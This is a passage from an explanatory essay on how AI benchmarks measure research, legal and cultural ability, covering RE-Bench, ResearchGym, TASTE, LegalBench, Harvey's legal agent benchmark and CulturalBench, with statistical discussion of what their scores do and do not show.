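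To see whether such differences matter, Kwa and colleagues rated tasks from RE-Bench and HCAST on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes or resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones that took people equally long. But they improved at a similar pace on both, with no sign that progress on messier tasks had stalled. Models also struggled when they had no easy way to check an answer. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required them to guess a hidden function while limiting their attempts to get information about it.

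Those results cover models up to early 2025, but the pattern has persisted. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that when progress is easy to verify, agents inside AI companies complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but that they are significantly weaker on other work.

METR's test of Claude Mythos Preview shows that a model can do very well on RE-Bench without doing equally well at less structured research. METR used an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of them. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to develop, test and implement those ideas. Claude Opus 4.6, which had passed 97% of its RE-Bench runs, found two. METR also found that Mythos Preview judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew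 overconfident conclusions. This is only one problem, but one would expect RE-Bench to miss these weaknesses. An agent with a reliable score doesn't need much judgment about an idea, because it can try it and see whether the score improves.

The evidence that clear feedback explains where agents are strong is weaker than it looks. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a LessWrong post, used METR's transcripts to test several explanations of why agents are much better at some tasks than others, and found little or no support for any of them. The author attributes this mostly to the limits of the data and the method, but has become more doubtful that simple, measurable properties of tasks can explain the pattern.

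Agents may also do well on RE-Bench partly because they have trained on similar tasks. METR notes that its test environments probably resemble those in which developers train models to get high scores, and tasks with a clear score are convenient for both training and testing. If training does explain part of their success, developers might improve models at messier work by finding ways to train them on it. A poor result on such work today would then be little guide to how long the weakness will last.

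### Replicating papers and inventing methods

Several newer tests cover more of the research process. In OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025), an agent has to replicate published machine-learning papers, which means understanding each paper, writing the code and running the experiments. This involves more kinds of work than speeding up one program, but the hardest scientific decisions are already in the paper, so the agent knows what method to use and roughly what result to expect.

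*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) removes the proposed method from five papers that leading conferences had selected for special presentation. It keeps each paper's data, evaluation code and baselines, which are the existing methods the paper set out to beat. The agent has to propose a new method, run experiments and try to outperform those baselines. The five papers yield 39 sub-tasks.

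An agent based on GPT-5 beat the baselines in only one of 15 evaluations, by 11.5%, and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. It rushed its experiments, managed its time and computing resources badly, relied too heavily on weak hypotheses and had trouble coordinating parallel experiments. Yet in one run it outperformed the solution from a paper that the ICML conference highlighted in 2025. Garikaparthi and colleagues call this a gap between capability and reliability. They found a similar gap in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2.

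Whether one success in 15 is impressive depends on how the agent will be used. An occasional success is enough for a company that can run it a hundred times and easily check the results, but not for a researcher who has the time and budget for only one run. The rate is also very uncertain. If the 15 evaluations are treated as independent, a 95% interval runs from about 1% to 30%.

ResearchGym still does not test whether an agent can choose a research question. Each task comes from a successful paper, so the agent starts with a problem already known to be solvable and worth publishing, which researchers usually cannot be sure of. The papers may also be in later models' training data, in which case the method would not be new to those models even if it is withheld from the agent's files.

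*ARE-bench* (2026) starts from real research sessions instead of finished papers. Its builders stop a session at the moment when a researcher makes a request, and save the workspace as it was just before the reply. The agent receives

$$(I_c, W_c),$$

where $W_c$ is the saved workspace at the stopping point $c$ and $I_c$ is a set of instructions. The instructions contain the request, a summary of the earlier requests, the conditions for accepting the work, and the available resources and limits. The builders grade the result against a checklist of yes-or-no items based on what the researcher wanted.

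This is closer to daily research than a speed test is, since a request can depend on half-finished files from weeks of work. But the builders simplify the problem before the agent sees it. Their summary keeps only the earlier context that is relevant and still valid, whereas a colleague joining the session would have to work out which old instructions still applied. They also add explicit conditions for accepting the work, which makes grading fairer but removes some of the uncertainty about what would count as success. The researcher still makes the request, and so has already chosen what to work on next.

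### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests that choice more directly. It gives models pairs of proposals for empirical AI safety research and asks which proposal experienced researchers in the field preferred. Anthropic, where Joren and Benton work, says this skill is worth testing because some proposals are much more important or tractable than others, and a poor initial direction can waste a lot of time.

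No program can compute which proposal is better, so the answer key consists of human preferences. Experts often disagree, so the builders looked for pairs on which they agreed. The resulting test has 92 pairs. In August 2026 the best model matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated that an experienced researcher would match it 77% of the time.

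With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a standard error of about five points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%, so the best model may have been only slightly better than chance. The gap between models and people is more certain, because a judge whose true accuracy was 77% would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring 60% or lower.

Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Because the test used so few pairs, this is weak evidence that models have become worse at judging proposals. But the results show no improvement like that on RE-Bench, where success rates rose from 1% to 97% in less than a year and a half.

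The scores may understate what the models could do. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the human judges spent only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and pointed out that the model used little computation and could not search the web. The judges and the model might both choose differently after an afternoon with the relevant literature. The selection of pairs also limits the result, since good judgment may matter most for pairs that divide experts.

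A more basic problem is that the experts could be wrong. A model would then lose points for disagreeing with them out of better judgment and gain points for sharing their prejudices. A stronger test would be to fund both proposals in each pair and see whose choices worked out, but that would cost far more than grading 92 answers.

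## Legal reasoning: LegalBench and the difference between answers and legal work

Guha and colleagues mostly avoided disputable answers like those in *TASTE* by choosing questions for LegalBench that have one clearly correct answer, so a program can usually grade the responses. But clients rarely pay a lawyer for an answer that is already clear. Newer tests that involve legal research and producing finished documents are closer to what clients pay for, and models score much lower on them.

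### Where the tasks came from

In August 2022 Guha and colleagues published a call for tasks and advertised it on mailing lists and at conferences on law and computing. Forty people and groups contributed, according to the LegalBench home page, *A collaboratively built large language model benchmark for legal reasoning*. An "interesting" task required a type of reasoning that the contributor thought worth measuring, often one from law students' assessments. A "useful" task was something a lawyer might realistically give a model, such as analysing a contract. The organisers checked each submission for legal correctness.

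Many of the tasks are older than the project. Some come from published datasets, and others from data that legal scholars had coded by hand for their own research and never released, such as data on what companies disclose about forced labour in their supply chains. Guha and colleagues often changed the older tasks considerably. CUAD, the contract dataset, was originally a test of finding clauses in long contracts. For LegalBench they removed the search by turning it into 38 yes/no tasks, each of which presents a single clause and a question about its type, such as whether it lets one party audit the other's books.

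LegalBench has 162 tasks with an average of 563 questions each, or about 91,000 questions in all. Of these tasks, 112 require a yes or no, 35 are multiple choice and only seven have open answers. Three collections of contracts supply 86 of the tasks, so an average that weights every task equally mainly measures how well a model reads contract clauses.

### From facts to a conclusion

American law schools teach students to reason in four steps: issue, rule, application and conclusion. Guha and colleagues illustrate the steps with an invented case in which Amy sues a manufacturer, BusinessMart, in federal court. The court can hear the case only if the two sides are citizens of different states, and a company's citizenship depends partly on its principal place of business. BusinessMart sells most of its goods in Texas, has a factory in Florida and has its headquarters in California, where its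 chief executive and board work.

1. **Issue.** The lawyer identifies the question that the facts raise. Here it is where BusinessMart has its principal place of business.
2. **Rule.** The lawyer recalls the relevant law. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the phrase means the place from which a company's senior officers direct and coordinate its activities.
3. **Application.** The lawyer connects the rule to the facts. The chief executive and the board are senior officers, and they work in California. The sales in Texas and the factory in Florida make no difference under this rule.
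4. **Conclusion.** BusinessMart's principal place of business is California.

LegalBench has tasks for each step and for two skills that do not fit the sequence: interpreting a legal text and understanding the function of an argument in a judge's opinion. The table gives GPT-4's average score in 2023 on each type of task.

| Type of reasoning | Example of what the model does | Tasks | GPT-4 in 2023 |
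|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | Decides whether a post on a legal-advice forum raises a question about housing law | 17 | 82.9% |
| Rule-recall | States the requirements for a class action | 5 | 59.2% |
| Rule-application | Explains how a rule applies to a set of facts | 12, shared with rule-conclusion | 82.2% free of errors, 79.7% with real analysis |
| Rule-conclusion | Gives only the outcome | 12 | 89.9% |
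| Interpretation | Decides whether an insurance policy covers a claim | 118 | 75.2% |
| Rhetorical understanding | Recognises whether a sentence in an opinion defines a term | 10 | 79.4% |

Rule-application and rule-conclusion use the same facts, but rule-conclusion scores only the outcome. In one question, Sophia from Nebraska sues Ava from Washington for $34,000. A federal court can't hear the case on the basis of their citizenship, because the claim would have to exceed $75,000. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "no" and gave that reason, but it also wrote that the parties were not from different states for legal purposes, because they were from different states. The answer is correct for rule-conclusion, but a person with legal training who read the explanation for rule-application marked it wrong.

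In 2023, mainly the larger models could explain their legal reasoning, so Guha and colleagues graded explanations from only GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-1. They also tested each step of the reasoning separately. But in an exam or a real case the steps depend on one another, and a lawyer who misses the issue will probably never look up the right rule.

### Hearsay and the right to sue

Two tasks show how the scoring works. In the first, the model reads a sentence or two about a piece of evidence and answers yes or no to whether it is hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as evidence that what it asserts is true. US courts generally exclude it from trials.

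In one example, the question at trial is whether Gerald was still alive just after Kathryn attacked him, and the evidence is that he said, "I was attacked by Kathryn." This is not hearsay, because anything Gerald said would prove that he was alive, whether or not it was true. In another, the question is whether Albert bought a knife, and Angela testifies that he shook his head when she asked him. This is hearsay, because the gesture was a statement.

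A program compares the model's answer with the key. Some tasks have many more answers of one kind than the other, so Guha and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which for a yes/no task is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{correct "yes" answers}}{\text{all true "yes" cases}} + \frac{\text{correct "no" answers}}{\text{all true "no" cases}}\right).$$

The published breakdown of the hearsay task covers 94 questions, of which 41 describe hearsay and 53 do not. A model that always answered "no" would get 56% of them right, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. GPT-4 correctly answered about 37 of the 41 and 41 of the 53, for a balanced accuracy of 84%.

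Despite that respectable score, GPT-4 had a serious weakness. Eleven of its 16 mistakes were on the 20 questions like Gerald's, in which someone offers a statement for a reason other than its truth. It answered nine of the 20 correctly, slightly worse than guessing. These questions test what is arguably the hardest part of the rule, and the part a student most needs to show they understand.

The hearsay task is also simpler than the law of evidence because it ignores the exceptions under which courts admit a lot of hearsay. For example, LegalBench correctly labels a death certificate as hearsay when a widow uses it to prove that her husband is dead, but a trial lawyer would also need to know that courts routinely admit death certificates.

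The other task concerns private rights of action, which let ordinary people sue under a statute instead of leaving enforcement to officials. The builders wrote 100 clauses modelled on state laws, half of which contain such a right. For example, a clause contains one if it lets an employee who was fired because a creditor was taking part of their wages sue for twice the wages lost. A clause that lets the attorney general seek an injunction doesn't count. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both scored at least 90%, though Guha and colleagues expect law students to be nearly perfect.

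Here the narrow task is close to a real job. Scholars studying how often state laws let people sue can't read every statute in fifty states, and a model that sorts clauses reliably would make the study possible. A high score is good evidence that a model can do this sorting, provided real clauses resemble the ones in the test, but much weaker evidence that it could advise the employee.

### LegalBench scores since 2023

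In 2023 Guha and colleagues tested 20 models. GPT-4 had the best average in every category, and it was weakest at recalling rules from memory. Within the interpretation category, it scored at least 88% on CUAD's short clauses but only 47.8% on multiple-choice questions about merger agreements.

Prompt wording also affected scores. On four of five tasks, GPT-3.5 scored up to 21 points higher when the instructions were in plain English than when they were in the language lawyers had used to label the data. Two testers could therefore report quite different scores for the same model if they worded their prompts differently.

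Most of the models tested in 2023 are now obsolete. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, keeps a current LegalBench table. On October 13, 2026, Claude Fable 5 led it with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The tenth-ranked model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 86.97%, so the top ten were within 1.6 points.

Scores have also risen little over several generations of models. GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to the GPT-4 of 2023, scores 80.46% in the same table, only eight points below the leader. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2026, scores 82.12%, almost the same as the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Either models have become only slightly better at legal work, or LegalBench no longer measures most of the improvement.

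### What short questions leave out

LegalBench has no long documents because most models could take in only a few pages of text when the project began. A lawyer's file may contain hundreds of pages, and the decisive fact may be in an attachment. Length already seemed to matter in 2023, when the three large commercial models averaged about 75% on company disclosures of one or two pages, well below their scores on single clauses. Current models can read far more, but LegalBench can't measure how well they use a long file.

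LegalBench also doesn't test drafting. No task requires a model to write a contract, a brief or a letter to a client. In the task on recalling rules, Guha and colleagues limited models to 150 tokens, roughly a paragraph.

LegalBench also involves very little legal research. In the rule-conclusion tasks, the prompt states the rule, so the model doesn't have to find it, check that it is still in force or reconcile it with a conflicting decision. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test from Vals AI, is meant to measure those skills. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 questions about US law, which took about four hours of attorney time per question. The agent can search the web and a database of court decisions for up to three hours. Its answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion in a rubric and its citations are correct.

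The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.8, gave fully correct answers to 42.9% of the questions. Without search tools it scored 8.7%, so its result depended heavily on finding and reading sources. The 13 models averaged 20.4% on questions that required reconciling several authorities and 29.9% on the others.

LegalBench would have been a poor guide to these results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is fifth in the LegalBench table with 87.40%, but got only 20.8% of the research questions fully right. Opus 4.8, which did twice as well at research, is fifty-third with 83.57%. Eleven models appear in both lists. One way to compare their order is Spearman's rank correlation,

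$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For these eleven models it is −0.44, so those with higher LegalBench scores tended to do worse at research. With so few models, a correlation at least this far from zero would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The negative sign may mean nothing, but the data certainly don't show that good answers to short questions go with good research.

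LegalBench is also mostly about American law. The main exception is a task with 9,300 questions on citizenship law in 190 countries, which a script generated from a survey. The conversion sometimes failed. For example, one question is which residence conditions Denmark sets for citizenship, but the expected answer is "Yes". Tests from other countries can go deeper. In *GPBam* (2026), models write complete solutions to cases in German public law. A panel of AI judges compares each solution with a reference solution and credits departures from it only if they are legally sound.

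LegalBench's most important omission may be cases on which lawyers could disagree. In one task, the model decides whether a contract falls under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods, or the common law, which governs services and land. If Alice sells Bob her bike, the Code applies. If she also agrees to pump up the tyres every week for a month, the contract covers both goods and a service, and the answer is less obvious. Guha and colleagues left out such mixed contracts, which they note can lead to expensive lawsuits. They also limited a task on telephone sales rules to clear violations and clear non-violations.

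These were sensible choices for a test with an answer key, but they removed many of the disputes that people take to lawyers. Some ambiguity remained. Vals AI discusses a question about where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe "notice requirements". The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. A model that cited Rule 5, which covers serving later documents, was marked wrong, even though the question does not specify which notice.

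Companies can exploit the gap between a test's name and its contents. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a press release in which the legal software company Paxton AI announced more than 94% accuracy on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The questions were about whether one case explicitly overruled another. They were easy enough that a program that looks only at which words occur, not their order, gets nearly all of them right. LegalBench's 162 tasks include one of this kind. A lawyer who read the headline would probably have concluded that the product rarely invents cases, which the test did not measure.

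### Harvey's test of finished work

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark on May 6, 2026. The first version had more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas and over 75,000 grading criteria, according to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026). That is about 60 criteria per task. The benchmark has since grown to 1,749 tasks.

Harvey modelled the tasks on how large law firms assign and review work. An agent gets an instruction and a client's documents, and must produce work that a senior lawyer could check. According to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, practising lawyers broke real client matters into jobs that a partner might give an associate, then wrote down what the partner or client would look for. In one example, the agent reads the contracts of a company that is for sale, finds the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and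 writes a report for the team handling the deal.

The agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. This rule produces low scores even for models that meet most of the criteria, but a report that omits just one important contract could still cost the buyer a great deal of money.

*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), published on May 26, reports Harvey's first scores. The five models it scored also appear in Vals AI's LegalBench table.

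| Model | LegalBench, October 2026 | Harvey's benchmark, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.52% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.30% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.25% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.60% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.12% | 5.4% |

The drop is so large partly because the first column gives credit for single answers and the second only for complete pieces of work. The models' order also changes, with GPT-5.5 falling from first of the five on LegalBench to fourth on Harvey's benchmark and Sonnet 4.6 rising from last to second.

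Five models are too few to establish a pattern, and the scores on Harvey's benchmark are based on very few passed tasks. Outside testers later used a private set of 120 tasks. If Harvey used a set of that size in May, Opus 4.7 passed eight or nine tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash passed one. The models' ranking also changed with the type of law. Opus 4.7 led on corporate transactions and funds, Sonnet 4.6 on privacy, tax and private clients, and GPT-5.5 on a third group that included regulated industries.

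Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. When the evaluation company Artificial Analysis later tested models on Harvey's tasks (*Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 8.1% with medium reasoning effort and 15.0% with the maximum. The table's two columns come from different companies using different software, so some of the disagreement between them may have nothing to do with legal ability.

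Harvey also has a commercial interest in the results. LawNext reports that investors recently valued the company at $11 billion. Grupen and colleagues conclude that no single model is good enough and that law firms should use several, which favors Harvey because it builds its product on other developers' models. They give no scores for associates doing the same tasks, so readers can't tell whether 7.1% is far below human performance. However, Harvey published most of its tasks and its grading software, and outside testers have also found low pass rates.

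In Harvey's records of how the agents worked, agents that checked a draft and then revised it had pass rates 1.5 points higher on average, a large difference when the best model passes 7.1%. Those that never went back to their draft did 1.2 points worse. Better models may revise more often, so this doesn't prove that revising caused the higher pass rates. LegalBench couldn't have revealed this pattern because its questions don't give models anything to revise.

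### Higher scores and invented facts

Scores on Harvey's tasks rose quickly over the following months. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 14.2%, and 13 of the 28 models passed no tasks. By November 19, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Argon first with 27.08%, followed by two Meta models, Muse Ember and Muse Spark Open, with 25.00% each. With 120 tasks, the leader's score has a standard error of about four points, so these three are effectively tied.

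Part of the rise from 7.1% to 27.08% came from changes to the test and to the software around the models. Before the November test, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could meet and replaced a source document that didn't match its task. Under an all-pass rule, one impossible criterion makes the whole task impossible. If the 17 were all in different tasks, about one task in seven would have been impossible to pass. Vals AI also improved the software around the models and does not treat its new scores as comparable with its old ones.

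The newer results allow a better comparison with LegalBench because eleven models appear in both of Vals AI's tables. The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.81, and a correlation that high would occur less than 1% of the time if the rankings were unrelated. Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder Full rank first and second of the eleven on both tests. The mismatch in the five-model table was therefore probably misleading, and LegalBench scores do give some indication of which models produce better legal documents.

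LegalBench probably agrees better with Harvey's benchmark than with the research test partly because LegalBench and Harvey's benchmark both give the model the text it needs. The agreement has exceptions. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 hold the top two places on LegalBench. Their successor, Fable 5.2, is not in that table, but it passed only 5.0% of the tasks in Vals AI's version of Harvey's benchmark and ranked thirty-seventh of 44. Even if the rankings agreed perfectly, a LegalBench score of 88% would not be an estimate of how many documents a lawyer could use.

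A rubric can list what a good report must contain, but it can't list everything that a model might make up. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual criteria in Vals AI's test, but that score doesn't show what else the documents contained. Artificial Analysis therefore worked with Harvey on a version that checks each document against its sources. In that version, a false statement that would mislead the reader on a point of substance reduces the score for the whole task to zero.

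This check appears to affect scores a great deal. Muse Wonder Full scored 23.3% in Vals AI's test but 13.1% in Artificial Analysis' version, where it made 0.62 misleading statements per task. GPT-6.2 Astra made only 0.06 per task, and its scores were much closer, at 16.3% and 15.0%. The two companies used different judges and software, so the check may not explain the whole difference. The clearest case is Muse Spark 1.3, which met 96.0% of the criteria, the most of any of the leading 15 models, but averaged 1.68 misleading statements per task. The highest score in early December was 20.8%, by OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2.

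### When good lawyers disagree

*LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) puts LegalBench and Harvey's benchmark in the same tradition, though they differ greatly in difficulty. Both treat quality as binary, since an answer is right or wrong and a document meets a criterion or doesn't. Both also assume that experts agree on these judgments. But in much legal work, one version is merely better than another, and experienced lawyers may disagree about which.

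LegalBench2, which Guha announced in September 2026, is a benchmark for that kind of judgment. Its tasks come from areas such as litigation, business transactions, arbitration and legal aid. Several attorneys compare pairs of responses to each task, and their preferences produce a ranking.

The call for contributions to LegalBench V2 gives the example of a litigator who needs a summary of a court ruling. One response states the court's holding accurately, but only after two paragraphs of procedural history, and omits the limits the court placed on it. The other opens with the holding, identifies the two facts that decided the case and explains how far the ruling reaches. Both would get full credit on a criterion such as "states the holding correctly", though few litigators would prefer the first. A more detailed rubric could separate these two, but it is harder to write criteria that catch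 a clause that is legally sound but too risky for a particular client. Ranjan, Ma and colleagues (2026) have collected both rubric scores and preferences from attorneys on the same 30 tasks, so the two methods can be compared directly.

Asking attorneys to compare every new model's work would be slow and expensive. A main purpose of the project is therefore to test autograders, which are AI systems that predict which of two responses an attorney would prefer. Disagreement among attorneys limits how well any autograder can do. If a share $p_i$ of attorneys prefers the first response in pair $i$, then a grader that always sides with the majority will agree with a randomly chosen attorney on

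$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(p_i,\,1-p_i)$$

of the $n$ pairs. If attorneys split three to one on every pair, the most that a grader can achieve is 75%. Read as an ordinary test score, that would look mediocre, although no grader that gives everyone the same verdict could do better.

Guha also proposes a separate leaderboard for each attorney, to record disagreements between attorneys instead of averaging them. A partner who wants cautious contracts and one who likes to open negotiations with an aggressive draft could then rank the same models differently and both be right.

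Judging by preference has a weakness that grading against an answer key doesn't, because an attorney who compares two briefs quickly may choose the better-written one without noticing that it cites a case that doesn't exist. Harvey's own studies with legal professionals are somewhat reassuring. According to Artificial Analysis, they found that invented content was a primary factor in which documents lawyers preferred. But lawyers can penalise only the inventions they notice, and checking a citation takes longer than reading a paragraph.

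## Cultural knowledge: CulturalBench and the majority answer

CulturalBench counts an answer as correct if most of the people consulted from the relevant place agree on it. It relies on agreement because degrees and licences can't identify experts in everyday culture. Attorneys have passed similar exams, but no exam certifies that someone knows how Peruvians greet their neighbours. People learn such customs by growing up somewhere, often without noticing.

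This standard is reasonable for many questions. If a question asks what people in a country usually eat at weddings, the answer is what the majority eats, and anyone who knows the country well can report it, even if they eat something else. The standard works less well when customs vary within the country, or when most people are mistaken about something, such as how a festival began.

### How a question gets in

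Chiu and colleagues asked people to propose questions from their own lives and revise them to make an AI model fail. This is red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. At least four of five local checkers then had to agree on the answer to each question.

The final version, from 2025, has 1,696 questions on 17 topics in 45 countries and regions. (The first version had 1,227, and some later papers still use it.) Coverage is broad but thin, with an average of about two questions for each of the 765 combinations of topic and region. A typical region has about 38 questions, and a score of 60% on 38 questions has a standard error of eight percentage points. CulturalBench can give a fair idea of how much a model knows about daily life around the world, but it has too few questions to measure knowledge of a single topic in a single region, such as how to greet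 people in Zimbabwe.

The strict agreement rule is there to make the benchmark robust. It protects against writers who mistake a family habit for a national custom, or who simply get something wrong. How well it works depends on how widely people share the answer. If a share $p$ of the population would give it, the chance that at least four of five randomly chosen people do so is

$$5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

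An answer that 90% of people would give passes 92% of the time. One that 60% would give still passes about a third of the time, so the rule removes most but not all contested questions. An answer that only 10% would give has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being counted as correct.

The formula assumes that the five people are a random sample. They had to read questions in English, so in many countries they were probably more educated and more urban than the general population. Five such people may agree about a custom that most of the country doesn't follow.

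### One question in two formats

CulturalBench comes in an Easy and a Hard version, which contain the same questions. One of them is what utensils the Chinese usually use. With invented options, the two formats might look like this:

| Easy: pick one of four | Hard: judge each answer separately |
|---|---|
| A. Only chopsticks | Chopsticks: true |
| B. Chopsticks and spoons (correct) | Spoons: true |
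| C. Knives and forks | Knives and forks: false |
| D. Only their hands | Hands: false |

In the Easy version, a model earns credit by picking B. In the Hard version, it has to get all four judgments right, so a model that accepts chopsticks but rejects spoons gets no credit.

A program can do fairly well on the Easy version without reading the questions, which is one reason to distrust it. Chiu and colleagues tested a program that picks the option most similar to the country's name. For example, "chopsticks" often appears near "China" in text, so a program that measures how closely words are related will connect the two. The program got 40.4% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. It would get about that score if it could identify one answer in five from the country's name and guessed the rest.

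A model that scores 40% on the Easy version may therefore have learned only which words go with which countries. This shortcut is much less useful in the Hard version, because a model can use it to rank four answers by how Chinese they sound but not to work out how many are true.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, scored 89.6% on the Easy version and 61.4% on the Hard one. Its Hard score was close to the top of the range Chiu and colleagues found for models, 28.7% to 61.5%, while people scored 92.4%. Scores are lower on the Hard version partly because a model has four chances to make a mistake on each question instead of one.

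Questions with several correct answers were especially difficult. The models averaged 20.9% on them, compared with 49.6% on questions with one correct answer. Chiu and colleagues think models tend to settle on a single answer, such as chopsticks when asked which utensils people in China usually use. But "usually" is vague, so a model may have learned that people in China use spoons and still reject that answer as not common enough.

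Models did worse on questions about North Africa, South America and the Middle East. They had no clear advantage on the culture of their developer's home region, since GPT-4o beat the French company Mistral's models on European culture and the Chinese company DeepSeek's models on Chinese culture. The regional gaps probably reflect how much text about each place was in the training data. They may also reflect differences in difficulty, because people in each region wrote their own questions, with no guarantee that the Moroccan and Canadian ones were equally hard.

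*CAReDiO* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026), a paper on training models to know more about particular cultures, reports newer scores for several models on about 14 cultures. The scores are from the first version of CulturalBench, so they aren't comparable with o1's.

| Model and set-up | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.79% | 59.54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.82% | 59.45% |
| GPT-4.1, told to answer as a person from the culture | 89.29% | 63.47% |
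| GPT-4.1, after training on the *CAReDiO* data | 90.32% | 63.54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.11% | 46.59% |
| Gemma 3 27B, after training on culture-related web text | 76.18% | 18.19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.01% | 38.90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after training on text from TikTok and Reddit | 72.28% | 27.34% |

GPT-5 did no better than the older GPT-4.1. If each of the 14 cultures has an average number of questions, the Hard scores have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so small differences between models mean little. *x1* (2026) reports 89.16% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 when it reasons before answering and 84.60% when it doesn't, scores typical of the Easy version. None of these models was among the leaders at the end of 2026, so these scores don't show how much the best current models have improved.

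The table also raises doubts about what the Hard version measures. Telling GPT-4.1 to answer as a local raised its Hard score by four points, almost exactly as much as training it on new cultural data did. The instruction contained no facts about the culture, so it may have helped by making clear whose view of "usually" mattered.

The results for the two smaller models are a stronger reason for doubt. After training on text from TikTok and Reddit, Qwen's Easy score barely changed, but its Hard score fell by more than 11 points. Gemma lost six points on the Easy version and 28 on the Hard one. The models probably did not lose that much cultural knowledge, since they still picked most of the right options on the Easy version. More likely, the training changed how readily they label a statement true, which affects the Hard score even if their knowledge is unchanged.

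### Questions written to defeat one model

Red-teaming also complicates comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B would each answer 70% of 1,000 draft questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The writers test their drafts on A and throw out half of the 700 that it gets right. Of the 650 questions left, A answers 350 correctly, or 54%. B still answers 70% correctly, so two equally knowledgeable models appear to be 16 points apart.

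In practice the writers revised questions as well as choosing among them, and different models' mistakes are usually related. A model trained on data similar to A's will probably fail many of the same questions, so the process lowers its score too, and by more than it lowers the score of a model trained on quite different text. Rankings on CulturalBench may therefore partly reflect how much each model resembles A, the model the writers were trying to defeat.

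The same effect can exaggerate progress. A new model that no longer makes A's mistakes will gain more on these questions than on a fair sample of questions about daily life. Comparisons between cultures are more reliable, provided writers everywhere worked against the same model and tried equally hard. If one region's writers were more persistent, models will appear to know less about that region.

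There is good reason to use red-teaming, because people asked to write questions about their own country tend to start with its most famous dishes and holidays, which any model knows. When a model answers those questions correctly, the writers have to think of something less obvious.

### One country with several majorities

Anyone who writes a question about a whole country assumes that there is a national answer. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in India. They recruited five people from each of five regions and asked each person 611 questions about everyday life. They then applied CulturalBench's four-out-of-five rule within each region.

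Every region had an accepted answer on 132 questions, but all five had the same answer on only 52 of these, or 39.4%. Asked about games at harvest festivals, people in the South named *jallikattu*, in which men try to hold on to a bull, and people in Central India named kite flying. People in all five regions agreed that cars may not have tinted windows, which is a matter of national law.

The figure is rough because it rests on only five people per region, and the comparison was strict. Madhusudan and colleagues counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about festive clothes, though the two are similar. A looser comparison would have found more agreement. Even so, the harvest games are a real difference, and a test with one answer for India has to either leave them out or give an answer that is wrong for some people.

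The outcome depends on who the annotators are. Asked about the usual gift for new parents, people in the North said jewelry, those in the South bangles, those in the East and West clothes, and those in Central India jewelry and sweets. If CulturalBench's five Indian annotators came from five different regions, they would probably disagree, and the question would be dropped. Five annotators from the North would probably agree, and jewelry would become the Indian answer.

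Models seem to have a similar bias. When Madhusudan and colleagues asked about India without naming a region, eight models chose answers from Central and North India 30–40% more often than chance would predict. When the question named a region, the models gave fully correct answers only 13.4% to 20.9% of the time. Giving about half credit for partly correct answers raised their scores to around 50%. A model that does well on a national test could still give people in Kolkata advice that suits Delhi.

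A national score can fail to show how well a model knows the individual peoples within a country. The Igbo, who live mainly in southeastern Nigeria, number in the tens of millions. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), people graded eight models' open-ended answers to 59 questions about Igbo culture. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had knowledge scores five times as high as the next best. These models are now old, but a gap that large would be hard to see in a benchmark that groups the Igbo with everyone else in Nigeria.

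### Agreement as a definition of competence

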